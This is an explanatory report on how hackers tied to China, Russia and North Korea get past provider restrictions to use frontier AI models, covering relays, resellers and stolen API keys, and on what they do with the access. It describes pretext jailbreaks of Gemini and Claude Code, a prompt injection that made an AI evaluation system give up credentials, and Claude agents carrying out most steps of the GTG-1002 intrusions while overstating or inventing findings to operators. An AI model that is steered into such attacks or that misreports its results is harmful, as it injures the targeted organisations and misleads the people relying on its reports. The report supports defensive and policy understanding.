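# How China, Russia and North Korea get access to frontier AI models, and what their hackers do with it

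## How access to frontier AI models is restricted

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. Three American companies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, develop many of the best-known ones, and none of them offers its service directly to the public in China, Russia or North Korea. Hackers with ties to each of the three states have still used the models. How they got access depends largely on what the provider, the company that runs a model and sells access to it, can find out about its users.

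### Ways of reaching a model

Most people use frontier models through an app or website such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, where they open an account and type requests. Programmers more often use an API, an interface through which their own software sends requests. Each request carries an API key, a secret code that the provider uses to identify and bill the customer. Large businesses may instead use a cloud platform, where a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google rents out models along with servers and storage. The cloud company may then hold the contract and billing records, so the model's developer deals less directly with the user.

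In all these cases, the provider hosts the model, keeping its files on machines the provider controls. Every request goes to those machines, so the provider can read, record or refuse it, and can close the account that sent it.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's files, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without an account or the developer's oversight. The developer cannot take the files back. People who lack the hardware can rent time on the model from a hosting company, which must manage its own accounts and keys.

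### Checks on where customers are and who owns them

Providers first restrict access by location. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists the places where customers may use its API, and it omits mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia and North Korea. OpenAI publishes no separate list of barred countries, and it does not support any place missing from this one. Google omits the same four places from its list for the Gemini API and AI Studio, its site for developers. The two companies do not follow a common standard, though. As of mid-2026, Afghanistan and Myanmar were only on OpenAI's list, and Venezuela was only on Google's.

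Google also directs people in unlisted places to Vertex AI, its cloud platform. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* reports that Google told the *Financial Times* in July 2026 that its AI tools were available in Hong Kong. Hong Kong is not on Google's list for developers, so Google probably meant that the tools were available through Vertex AI.

A country block relies mainly on the internet address a request comes from, which for most honest users shows the country they are in. A connection can be made to seem to start elsewhere with a VPN or a residential proxy, a service that sends traffic through home or mobile connections so that it seems to come from an ordinary user there. The block also catches people it was not meant to exclude. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that customers may lose access while travelling, and that the error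 can persist after they return home.

Payment details give the provider a second clue to a user's location. OpenAI blocks customers who use payment methods from outside its supported countries. Anthropic, in support pages from June 2025, told customers to check its list of supported billing locations and to make sure that a card's billing address matched its country of origin. Such a check can establish where a card comes from but not who is using the model, so somebody in a supported country who pays on another person's behalf will pass it. A phone check, in which the user enters a code sent by text message, shows only that somebody could read a message sent to that number. OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid customers to buy, sell or transfer API keys, but a key works for anyone who has it.

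Restrictions based on location don't stop a Chinese company from opening an office in Singapore and signing up from there. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that firms located in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran already had no access to Anthropic's commercial services by September 2025, but that some were getting in through foreign subsidiaries. That month Anthropic began restricting access by ownership as well. Under its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, the company refuses any organisation, wherever it operates, whose ownership subjects it to control from an unsupported region. That includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in one. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* adds that the rule also affects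 customers who get access through third-party cloud providers.

Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries from using Claude. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer, and subsidiaries abroad face the same pressure. The subsidiaries could also use Claude's answers to train competing models.

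Anthropic restated the rule in a usage policy that took effect on 12 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that the policy bars entities that are incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or that are majority-owned or controlled by people or organisations there. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the policy mentions individuals as owners, which the 50% test of 2025 did not.

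OpenAI and Google restrict access differently. Both confirmed to the *Financial Times* that they supply Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three companies on a Pentagon list of firms that Washington accuses of ties to the Chinese military. The sales are legal. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," OpenAI told the newspaper, as quoted by The Next Web. OpenAI says it can serve some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. The month before, however, it had suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba because it suspected them of copying its models, and had reported the matter to the US government.

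EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's newest rule, which applies from 20 November 2026, requires approval for outside services that connect users directly to its models, such as routers and gateways that pass requests to several providers. These services must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. The rule addresses the problem that a provider receiving thousands of people's requests through one middleman's account may know very little about any of those people.

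Ownership rules rely on company registers, contracts and what customers disclose. They can stop a subsidiary that applies under its own name, and they matter a good deal to commercial competition between American and Chinese AI companies. They do much less to stop hackers, who do not usually disclose their affiliations. The rules are hard to apply even to companies. Anthropic has acknowledged difficulties in enforcing its own rules, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*, and Google concedes that sophisticated actors can get around limits set by country.

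### Checks on what users do

Once a user has access, the provider has to judge how they use it. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with breaking into a stranger's computer, but a model has little to go on except the conversation. A question about a flaw in a mail server can be worded the same way whether it comes from the administrator who has to fix it, a student or a thief.

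Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a hacker with ties to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the hacker had already compromised. Gemini declined on safety grounds. The hacker then posed as a contestant in a "capture-the-flag" exercise, a legal competition in which people practise breaking into specially prepared systems, and Gemini gave information that could help to exploit the system. This was a very simple jailbreak, a way of wording or arranging requests that gets a model to give help it is trained to refuse. The hacker later used the same pretext for other work, including phishing. Google's analysts point out that the questions would have been harmless if a real contestant had asked them.

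Providers therefore add classifiers, separate programs that read requests or answers and flag or block harmful ones. A provider can update a classifier without retraining the model, and a false story that gets past the model may not get past the classifier. But the classifier also works from text and faces the same trade-off. Strict settings obstruct professional network defenders, while lenient settings let more attackers through. After the capture-the-flag episode, Google strengthened both its classifiers and the model.

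To monitor accounts, a provider's staff and automated systems can review weeks of activity rather than a single exchange, compare accounts that behave alike, and match what users paste into the chat with known criminal servers or code. Hackers sometimes reveal these details themselves. Members of an Iranian state-sponsored group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained an encryption key and the address of the server from which they controlled their malware, and Google Threat Intelligence Group used the information to disrupt the wider campaign. Providers cannot see what users do with an answer on their own computers, or what parts of a project they do with a competitor's model. If an attacker uses a stolen API key, the activity appears under the name of a legitimate customer. Attackers can also spread requests over an account pool, many accounts managed as one, so that each looks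 unremarkable.

Identity checks come closest to establishing who a user is. The provider asks for an official document, perhaps with a live picture of the user's face, before it opens an account or unlocks a sensitive capability. Banks have long done the same and call it "know your customer". The check can only show that a document exists and that a face appears to match it, so people can still pass with forged or borrowed documents. Google Threat Intelligence Group found sellers on underground forums advertising AI-generated images for getting past these checks.

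As a last resort, AI companies ban accounts. Google disables the accounts and projects of hackers it detects, and Anthropic says it also passes what it learns to authorities and other companies where appropriate. A ban comes after at least some of the harm is done, and the banned user can try to open another account.

### Three routes to the same capability

All these safeguards (everything a provider does to prevent misuse) concern disguised use of a hosted model. This route appeals to hackers because it gives them the model at full strength, but it also gives the provider a running record of their work. Nearly everything the public knows about state hackers' use of frontier models comes from such records, so the known cases are those in which the hackers were caught. Providers then choose which of these cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report are the most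 notable and novel it found, and are not typical.

Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another to copy its abilities. It begins with hosted access to the original model, often on a very large scale. Anthropic told the US Congress that it believed Alibaba had run more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through fake accounts. The original provider has no control over a successful copy. Distillation takes an AI developer's skills and computing power, so a hacking group is more likely to use a distilled model than to make one.

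Hackers can also use an open-weight model, which they can download without deceiving anyone. In June 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group identified malware that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, was using against Ukraine. The malware got its commands from an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family. It reached the model through the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, probably with stolen access tokens. If the hackers had run the model on their own machines, no outside company would have had logs to examine.

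### The stages of an intrusion

Breaking into an organisation's network involves several fairly different tasks. Attackers start with reconnaissance, finding out who works there, which systems can be reached from the internet and what software those systems run. They may then get in by phishing, which means sending a deceptive email that gets an employee to give up a password, or by exploiting a software flaw. The most prized flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed.

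The first computer that hackers reach is seldom the one they want. So they move through the network, collecting more passwords and wider permissions, and set up a hidden channel, called command and control, for sending instructions from outside. They also try to make sure they can get back in if somebody resets a password. Finally, they copy what they came for out of the network. Security specialists call the whole sequence the kill chain.

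A language model can help with any of these jobs, and much of that help is routine. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a suspected China-linked hacker who used Gemini for initial research on targets and for help with phishing, moving through the network, command and control, and removing data. The hacker also asked about cloud systems they apparently did not know. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that public worry about AI finding software flaws at scale is reasonable but too narrow, because the greater risk is that AI speeds up every stage of an attack. Anthropic calls the difference between what attackers do with AI and what they could have done without it "uplift", and estimates it from the speed, scale and depth of an operation.

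AI seemed to give state hackers little help when their use of it first became public. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that they had shut down accounts belonging to five state-affiliated groups, two from China and one each from Russia, North Korea and Iran. The hackers had used AI to translate technical papers, look up public information, fix errors in code and draft text suitable for phishing emails. The Russian group, APT28, which Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, had also researched satellite communications and radar imaging. Microsoft considered AI another productivity tool for the hackers and reported no significant attacks that relied on it. OpenAI judged that its GPT-4 model added only a little to what ordinary tools already offered. Sixteen months after the disclosure, APT28's malware was querying an AI model in live operations. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting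 that AI directly carried out or coordinated the work in most of its published hacking cases. Many of these cases involved agents, which are models that use tools and carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. People still picked the targets and reviewed the results.

### How investigators decide who was responsible

Microsoft and OpenAI could identify the five groups because Microsoft had been tracking them for years. Attribution, the judgement of who was behind an operation, mostly involves comparing the intruders' servers, domain names, code, working habits and victims with those seen in earlier operations. What the intruders steal can also suggest a motive, since a group that takes only diplomatic correspondence is probably not after money. AI providers can also examine the requests a hacker sends to their models, which can show what the hacker was trying to do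 and sometimes for whom.

Investigators attribute hacking with varying certainty. A state-sponsored group is one they judge to work for a government, while a state-linked group shows ties to a government but the evidence falls short of that judgement. In its 2025 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group calls APT28 "government-backed" and describes other hackers as "China-nexus" or "suspected China-nexus". It does not attribute one experimental piece of malware to anyone, though the file names suggested financially motivated criminals.

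A hacker's language alone is not enough to justify either term. Millions of people outside Russia speak Russian, and Russian-speaking criminals run a large part of the underground trade in hacking tools. Chinese is also spoken in Taiwan, Singapore and a worldwide diaspora. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a French-speaking thief, a suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters, who ran a shop for stolen payment cards on a web address imitating that of the French national police. The thief's use of French is no reason to conclude that the French state was behind the shop.

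Anthropic gives much more evidence about a Russian-speaking operator in the same report. The targets included Ukrainian and other European government bodies and makers of military drones, and the methods resembled those of Russian state espionage. Anthropic says its attribution is "consistent with" public reporting that ties the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments say is part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. This cautious wording means that the evidence fits that attribution but may fit others too.

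Skill also used to help investigators work out who was behind an attack, because only a well-funded service could sustain a complicated campaign against many victims at once. Anthropic now considers this clue unreliable because an activist with stolen API keys used AI to sustain the kind of campaign that would have needed a team of specialists a year earlier. Investigators have to rely more on the choice of targets and on technical traces.

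Outsiders can check some of those traces using malware samples and domain registration records, and victims can examine their own systems. Ukraine's government computer emergency team also reported the APT28 malware, under a different name, so that finding does not depend on Google's account alone. Generally, only the provider can see the hackers' prompts and account details, and it may have interests of its own. Anthropic, for example, called for strong export controls against authoritarian states when it announced its ownership rule. That is no reason to think its attributions are false, but readers have to trust a provider's judgement as well as its honesty when only it has seen the logs.

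## VPNs, botnets, pooled accounts and stolen keys

Two hacking groups with links to China have tried to make AI accounts disposable, so that a ban would do little to disrupt them. Google Threat Intelligence Group described them in May 2026 as UNC6201 and UNC5673. "UNC" stands for "uncategorised", which means Google has grouped the activity together but has not yet matched it to an organisation it knows well.

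UNC6201 tried to use a publicly available program that signs up for premium accounts with AI providers and immediately cancels them. The program allegedly automates the whole process, including CAPTCHAs and text-message verification codes. Google believes that hackers use such methods to run their operations on free trials and to have new accounts ready when a provider bans the old ones. It does not say whether UNC6201's attempt succeeded or how many accounts the group obtained.

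UNC5673, which has mostly targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used relay software to combine several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts into a pool. A relay is a server that forwards each request through one of the accounts and returns the answer. Members of a group can share the accounts, split the cost and keep working if a provider closes one.

This is the clearest public account of how state-linked hackers organise their access to frontier models, but it has gaps. Google does not publish its reasons for calling both groups "PRC-nexus", a weaker label than "government-backed", or explain what they did with the accounts. It drew on Gemini's records, work for hacking victims and other research, but does not specify which of these revealed the relay. Outsiders can examine the software on a public code-sharing site but cannot confirm who ran it. Many law-abiding programmers use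 similar software to manage several subscriptions.

### The path of a relayed request

A provider normally has a user's internet address and payment details as well as the text of the conversation. When the user goes through a relay, the provider still receives the text but loses nearly all the other information about the user.

The hacker's software sends its request to the relay instead of the provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how the relay checks who is calling, selects an account and forwards the request. The connections to and from the relay are encrypted, but according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), the relay ends the user's connection and opens its own to the provider, so it handles prompts, files and instructions to tools in plain text. The provider receives the request from the relay's address, under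 an account that the relay's operator controls. The answer returns through the relay.

A hacker can connect to the relay through a VPN, which hides the hacker's address even from the relay's operator. The relay can then connect to the provider through a residential proxy, which hides the relay's address from the provider.

None of these hops hides the request, because the model has to read it, so a provider can still notice that somebody wants help with malware. It is harder to connect that request with the person's other work once a relay has spread their requests over a pool of accounts and mixed them with strangers' requests. Google recommends that providers look for signs of the relays in their network data.

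### VPNs and borrowed home connections

A VPN, or virtual private network, sends a user's traffic through a server somewhere else. Commercial VPN companies mostly keep these servers in data centres, which few ordinary chat users connect from. Public records show which company holds a block of IP addresses, so an AI provider can often tell when a connection comes from a data centre. Many customers also share each server, which makes any one of them somewhat harder to single out, but an AI provider that has seen abuse from a server can look more closely at everyone else who uses it.

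A shared VPN exit can also help investigators connect accounts. Anthropic found the same commercial VPN exit in two of three related cases in which people linked to Chinese local police and state security used Claude to monitor dissidents. A shared exit is weak evidence on its own, because strangers often use the same one, but it adds some support for a link when the people using the accounts are also doing similar work for similar institutions.

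A VPN is often enough to hide a user's location. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used VPNs to reach Claude while looking for ways to buy goods that European trade controls kept from Russian customers. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, says she uses Claude in mainland China through a VPN's Singapore exit without setting off an identity check. She also notes that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026. Some of that use probably comes from users in China, though Singapore has plenty of programmers of its own. A new account may also need a foreign phone number or bank card, which VPN users have to get elsewhere.

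Residential proxies give better cover because their addresses belong to real households or mobile customers. A provider that blocks such an address may lock out an innocent user. The proxy service can also move a customer's traffic from one home to another, so a block achieves little. This requires a very large supply of connections. Some people knowingly rent out their own, and others install a free app without realising that it contains proxy software. Proxy services also get connections from botnets, which are networks of infected devices controlled by one operator.

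In May 2024 the US Justice Department announced the takedown of 911 S5, a residential proxy service that ran on infected home computers, and the arrest of the Chinese national it accused of running the service. The department linked the network to more than 19 million internet addresses. Many of the computers' owners had installed free VPN programs that came with the malware. Criminals paid to use the connections, and some committed large-scale fraud against American pandemic relief programmes.

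Google acted against another large residential proxy network, IPIDEA, in January 2026. In a single week that month, it had seen more than 550 hacking groups using the network's addresses, including groups from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Google described activity such as guessing passwords and getting into victims' systems, which doesn't prove that the groups also used the network to reach Gemini or Claude.

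There is little evidence of botnet traffic to AI models. Anthropic reports that operators affiliated with Alibaba, whom it accuses of copying Claude's abilities, used residential proxies and nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to access the model. Anthropic does not name any proxy service or say whether the traffic passed through infected devices, as in a botnet, or through the connections of people who had agreed to share them.

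APT27, another hacking group with ties to China, used Gemini to help develop a program for managing a fleet of devices. Google thinks the group probably wanted it for its own operational relay box network, a chain of devices that hackers use to disguise where an attack comes from. The program sent traffic through three devices in a row, while a VPN typically uses one. It also supported mobile Wi-Fi units and routers, which suggests to Google that the group meant to get residential IP addresses through SIM cards. Such a network could in principle also hide visits to AI providers, but Google connects it only with hiding intrusions.

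### The access resellers

Most people in China who want Claude pay an access reseller rather than build their own relay. A reseller, called a "transfer station" in Chinese, is a middleman who sells model access to people the provider does not serve. Qian, who drew on public discussions and informal conversations, found resellers operating openly on shopping sites, social media and code-sharing sites. Customers point their software at the reseller's server and pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, so they don't need a VPN or a foreign bank card. Community lists rank the better-known resellers by price and reliability.

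Most customers are unremarkable. Qian mentions professors, students, programmers, hobbyists and companies that use the models in their own products. Some customers are smaller resellers who buy wholesale, and others are criminals. Anthropic traced a network of more than 20 fake dating apps to a Chinese studio that got Claude through resellers. A state hacker would be hard to pick out among these customers.

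Resellers often charge one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, the small chunks of text by which providers bill. That is a discount of roughly 85%, at about seven yuan to the dollar. They can afford it partly because they pay little for access themselves. Qian describes resellers who collect free credit meant for new customers, exploit discounts for companies and universities, or divide one flat-rate subscription among several people. Resellers also get accounts using stolen bank cards, but she could not establish how many accounts they get this way. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, lists similar methods and adds that some resellers send requests through companies' poorly protected customer-support chatbots.

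Account merchants register or acquire accounts in bulk, and other firms provide foreign phone numbers or ways to pay from inside China. Some suppliers recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks. The reseller runs the relay, spreads requests across accounts and replaces those that providers close. Hardly anyone controls the whole chain, so a ban on one reseller leaves its suppliers and customers free to find another. Qian estimates that a new relay can be running within hours. She also doubts that Clio, which Anthropic uses to look for suspicious patterns across accounts, would easily catch an attack deliberately split into innocent-looking parts.

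*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, examined 513 open-source projects that turn the free access built into a chatbot or coding assistant into an API that other software can use. The projects drew on 64 services, and just over half of the projects used at least one of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT. One project turned the customer-support chatbot of Chipotle, an American restaurant chain, into a coding assistant. Of the 1,588 routes the researchers traced from these projects to a model, 19.1% had software for selecting or rotating accounts. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could examine, 58 explicitly banned at least one of the practices involved.

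Most of the projects (93%) dated from 2026. The practice is clearly growing, although the count would miss older projects that had already disappeared. The number of software projects is also a poor guide to the number of customers. Ten projects had received 89% of the stars that users of the code-sharing site give to projects they like, so many of the others may have hardly any users.

### What the buyer gets

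A reseller's customers cannot see which model answered them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers, and tested three of them in detail. It checked 24 model connections by fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its answers to carefully chosen questions, and 11 failed. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

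Fingerprinting is probabilistic, and a poor score could have a cause other than a cheaper model, so the researchers treat a match with a different model as evidence of substitution rather than proof. The safety results were just as erratic, with some connections scoring lower for harmfulness than the official model and others scoring nearly twice as high. A hacker who buys from a reseller may therefore get a model that refuses less, but could also pay for a frontier model and receive a much weaker one.

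*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models at 20 resellers by asking GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 the same factual questions through the resellers and through the official APIs. The answers differed suspiciously at seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price, and at two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few resellers, the gap between the price groups could still be chance. When the researchers retested 35 combinations of reseller and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had switched between suspicious and normal, so a customer can't rely on a single test for long.

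Five resellers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. The researchers could not tell whether these resellers had added hidden text to the requests or miscounted the tokens. Account records at one of them confirmed that customers paid for the extra tokens.

Wu and colleagues included only resellers that had an English interface and accepted credit cards or PayPal, leaving out those that required cryptocurrency. This kept the experiment simple but excluded much of the Chinese market and probably the sellers most appealing to buyers with something to hide.

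Buyers also expose their work to the reseller, who can keep every prompt and answer. Chinese developers told Qian that some resellers make their real profit by selling these records, though she could not verify that this happens systematically. Anthropic has since reported that some proxy networks save conversations and sell them to AI companies, which use them to train their own models. Anthropic has a commercial reason to discourage people from using resellers, but independent researchers have also caught relays misusing the data that passes through them.

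Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid relays bought through shopping sites and 400 free ones from public communities. Nine relays inserted malicious code into the answers. Seventeen used Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose private key the researchers had exposed to it. Wu and colleagues found no malicious code in 3,332 answers, but they sent simple requests without credentials or working tools, so a malicious relay would have had little to steal.

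A state hacker's prompts may contain the names of targets, stolen passwords and unfinished malware. An intelligence service would probably not want a seller on a shopping site to have those prompts. That may be one reason UNC5673 used relay software itself, although Google does not explain the choice. A private relay keeps the records within the group, but the group must then find its own accounts and replace the ones that providers ban.

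### Stolen keys

A hacker with a stolen API key does not need to open an account. The key belongs to a customer the provider has already accepted, who has a working payment method and perhaps a long history of normal use.

Many keys leak through carelessness, as when a programmer writes a key into a program's code and then publishes the code. Anthropic lists public code, phone apps, websites and chatbots among the places where customers have exposed their keys. Thieves search these places in bulk. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for keys and passwords of every kind.

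Other thieves take keys from programmers' computers. According to the trade publication SecurityBrief, Google's September 2026 findings include password-stealing malware that now looks for coding assistants' settings files, which may contain keys in plain text. Criminals have also tampered with software that AI developers depend on. In March 2026, the group UNC6780 claimed to have compromised several popular open-source projects, including one that connects programs to many AI providers. Google warned that this could expose many API keys. The group also collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*.

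Relays attract thieves because they hold many keys in one place. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that thieves target the keys of people who use common relay platforms, often in countries that restrict AI services. It also describes a hacking toolkit that its sellers advertised as a custom-made AI, but that actually used stolen keys to run on Gemini and other public models.

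Liu and colleagues leaked one of their own OpenAI API keys to see what would happen, and strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens. The researchers also set up poorly protected relays as decoys, which processed 2 billion billed tokens. People who used the decoys revealed 99 more credentials. An attacker who finds such a relay could get free use of a model and more stolen credentials.

Anthropic says a stolen credential gives a hacker loot, compute and cover all at once. The loot is the credential's resale value. SecurityBrief reports that average prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled during 2026, so there are clearly buyers. The compute is computing power that the victim pays for. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

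A stolen key hides the attacker behind the victim's identity. In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media organisations for a month, using stolen keys for all access to AI models. The activist's software switched among several keys, which spread the requests across different customers' accounts and mixed them with normal traffic. The victim may still notice an unexpected bill and cancel the key, and the provider can still read the requests. Anthropic eventually identified the activist's campaign, but by then the activist had got into the systems of at least 14 organisations.

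A Russian-speaking criminal group shows how a single theft can supply all three. Anthropic, which labels the groups it catches misusing AI, calls this one GTG-50020. The group broke into hotel-booking and financial technology companies, and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data. It then turned to the AI industry. The hackers planted instructions in material that one AI company's automated system for evaluating software processed. The system followed the instructions and handed over its credentials, including API keys from several AI providers.

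GTG-50020 switched to the stolen keys and continued attacking both the company and unrelated targets. Using similar methods, it attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Anthropic says the hackers took the keys from its customers and never got into its own systems. Only Anthropic can confirm the failed attempts, and it has an interest in saying that its unreleased models are secure. The account is still useful to customers because it shows that an AI company's suppliers and testers may hold keys worth stealing.

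GTG-50021, a criminal group whose members speak Russian and Ukrainian, advertised cheap access to Claude, sent customers' requests to a different model and installed software that stole their real Anthropic credentials. It then sold the credentials to other resellers, whose customers could have been using the stolen accounts. Independent researchers found similar practices elsewhere in the market, where some resellers appear to substitute models and others misuse credentials.

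Both groups appear to be after money, and Anthropic does not connect either with a government.

### Whether states buy from the same market

The best evidence that state institutions use resellers concerns scientists rather than hackers. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study a dangerous virus at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions in places where Claude is not available. The platform hid its location by sending traffic through relays in the United States. Its developers also used Claude through grey-market resellers and fake accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays, but the operator was back within days.

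In another case, a reseller's relay served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used Claude to draft a grant application for a state-associated infectious disease laboratory. The operator logged in through proxies that Anthropic had already linked to a banned account farm, a business that creates accounts in bulk. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm. It does not name the countries or institutions in either case, so readers can't check the findings or tell whether China, Russia or North Korea was involved.

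The evidence about state hackers is less direct. Of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified, 11 had built their services on open-source relay programs. UNC5673 used the same type of software, but anyone can download it, so this doesn't show that the group was a reseller's customer. Google also writes that hackers use account-pooling services, but doesn't name the groups. APT28's malware probably relied on stolen access tokens in 2025, which the group could equally have bought or stolen itself. Anthropic reports that malicious actors buy stolen keys from brokers for use in attacks, but the users of stolen keys that it describes in detail are criminals and an activist.

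A capable state group may not need the market. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects UNC6508, a group with alleged links to China, of running open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into. The group would be using its victims' computing power, and no AI provider would see the prompts.

Even if state groups routinely bought access from resellers, the purchases would be difficult to detect. The provider would see the reseller's account and address, and the reseller might know the buyer only by a username and a payment. Unless the hackers revealed who they were in their prompts, investigators would probably need the reseller's records to prove the sale.

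## Two Chinese hacking operations run through Claude Code

The best-known case of state hackers using a frontier model became public in November 2025. In September, Anthropic had detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to attack companies and government agencies in several countries. Claude Code writes software and runs it on the user's computer. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it.

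How the group got its accounts is unclear. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) records the sworn testimony of Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in AI models. Graham said the hackers had used sophisticated network infrastructure to get round Anthropic's safeguards. That could mean VPNs, residential proxies, a pool of accounts or some mixture.

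### How GTG-1002 divided the work

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a program, called a framework, at the centre of the operation. After an operator entered a target, the framework split the intrusion into small jobs, gave them to several copies of Claude and used the results to choose the next jobs. The copies could work on several targets at once and kept separate notes on each, so an operator could return to an intrusion days later without working out where it had stopped.

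Claude Code refuses crude requests. When Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, asked it outright for a hacking program, it bluntly refused. The operators of GTG-1002 therefore claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing defences. Real firms do this work, known as penetration testing, and it can look much like a genuine break-in. The framework made the story easier to keep up, because Claude received each job without the rest of the plan and no single job looked very suspicious.

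The pretext worked long enough for the hackers to get into some of their targets. Graham testified that Anthropic caught the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Two weeks was a long time, since the agents could finish a substantial job in a few hours. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually exposed the hackers. The company then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them.

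Once people had picked the targets, Claude did the reconnaissance with almost no guidance. It catalogued each organisation's systems and looked for weak points. In one of the successful intrusions, it also mapped the internal network and identified the databases that seemed most valuable.

Claude then researched possible flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested whether the code would work. It had to wait for a person to approve the attack before going further. In one example, the agents spent one to four hours finding a flaw, getting in through it and looking around inside. The operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and giving permission.

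After a break-in, Claude collected passwords and other credentials. The operators reviewed them and decided whether to let it go further into the network. With their approval, Claude tried the credentials on one system after another and worked out what each credential opened.

Claude worked most independently when handling data. At one technology company, it searched the databases for proprietary information and sorted what it found by its value to an intelligence service. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours, during which it also created an account through which the hackers could return. The operator needed five to twenty minutes to review the results and decide what to take. Claude documented the whole intrusion as it went, and Anthropic has some evidence that the operators later handed their access to other teams for longer-term spying.

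The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* puts the number at four. Some press coverage confused targets with victims and reported at least 30 breaches. Four intrusions would still be useful to an intelligence service, because Anthropic says the hackers got into major technology companies and government agencies.

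Claude also often overstated its findings to the operators and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic does not say how many times this happened. The operators had to check Claude's results, which must have used up some of the time they saved by using it. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

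### What the 80–90% figure measures

Nearly every account of the case repeats Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, but Anthropic has described that work in several ways. In the full report, Anthropic applied the figure to "tactical" work, meaning the individual technical steps of an intrusion. In a shorter post under the same title, it applied the figure to the whole campaign. Graham told Congress that the figure was a share of the work people previously had to do.

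The tactical version of the estimate is the most defensible, because Anthropic based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, all of which it could see in its own records. Those records would show much less of what the hackers did without Claude, such as planning the campaign or discussing which organisations to attack.

They had also built the framework. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, calls this the hardest part of the system and says it took a great deal of human work. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, people also had to connect Claude to other programs, which required planning and programming skill. A group that can reuse its framework against hundreds of targets needs very little of this work per target. GTG-1002 had about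 30 targets before Anthropic banned its accounts.

Anthropic's estimate that humans contributed 10 to 20% of the effort probably doesn't measure time. In the two examples for which Anthropic gives durations, the operator's part took somewhere between 1% and 14% of the total. It is also unclear how to weigh a two-minute decision to attack a government agency against an hour of automated searching. People made all of the critical decisions, which Anthropic puts at perhaps four to six per intrusion.

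Klein also told CyberScoop that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people, whereas a single operator could run the framework. This estimate is still one company's judgement, but it describes what the hackers gained from AI, which the percentage alone does not. An ordinary scanning program also performs thousands of operations after a single command, and nobody would say that it had carried out most of an intrusion. Unlike such a program, Claude could interpret what it found and choose its next step.

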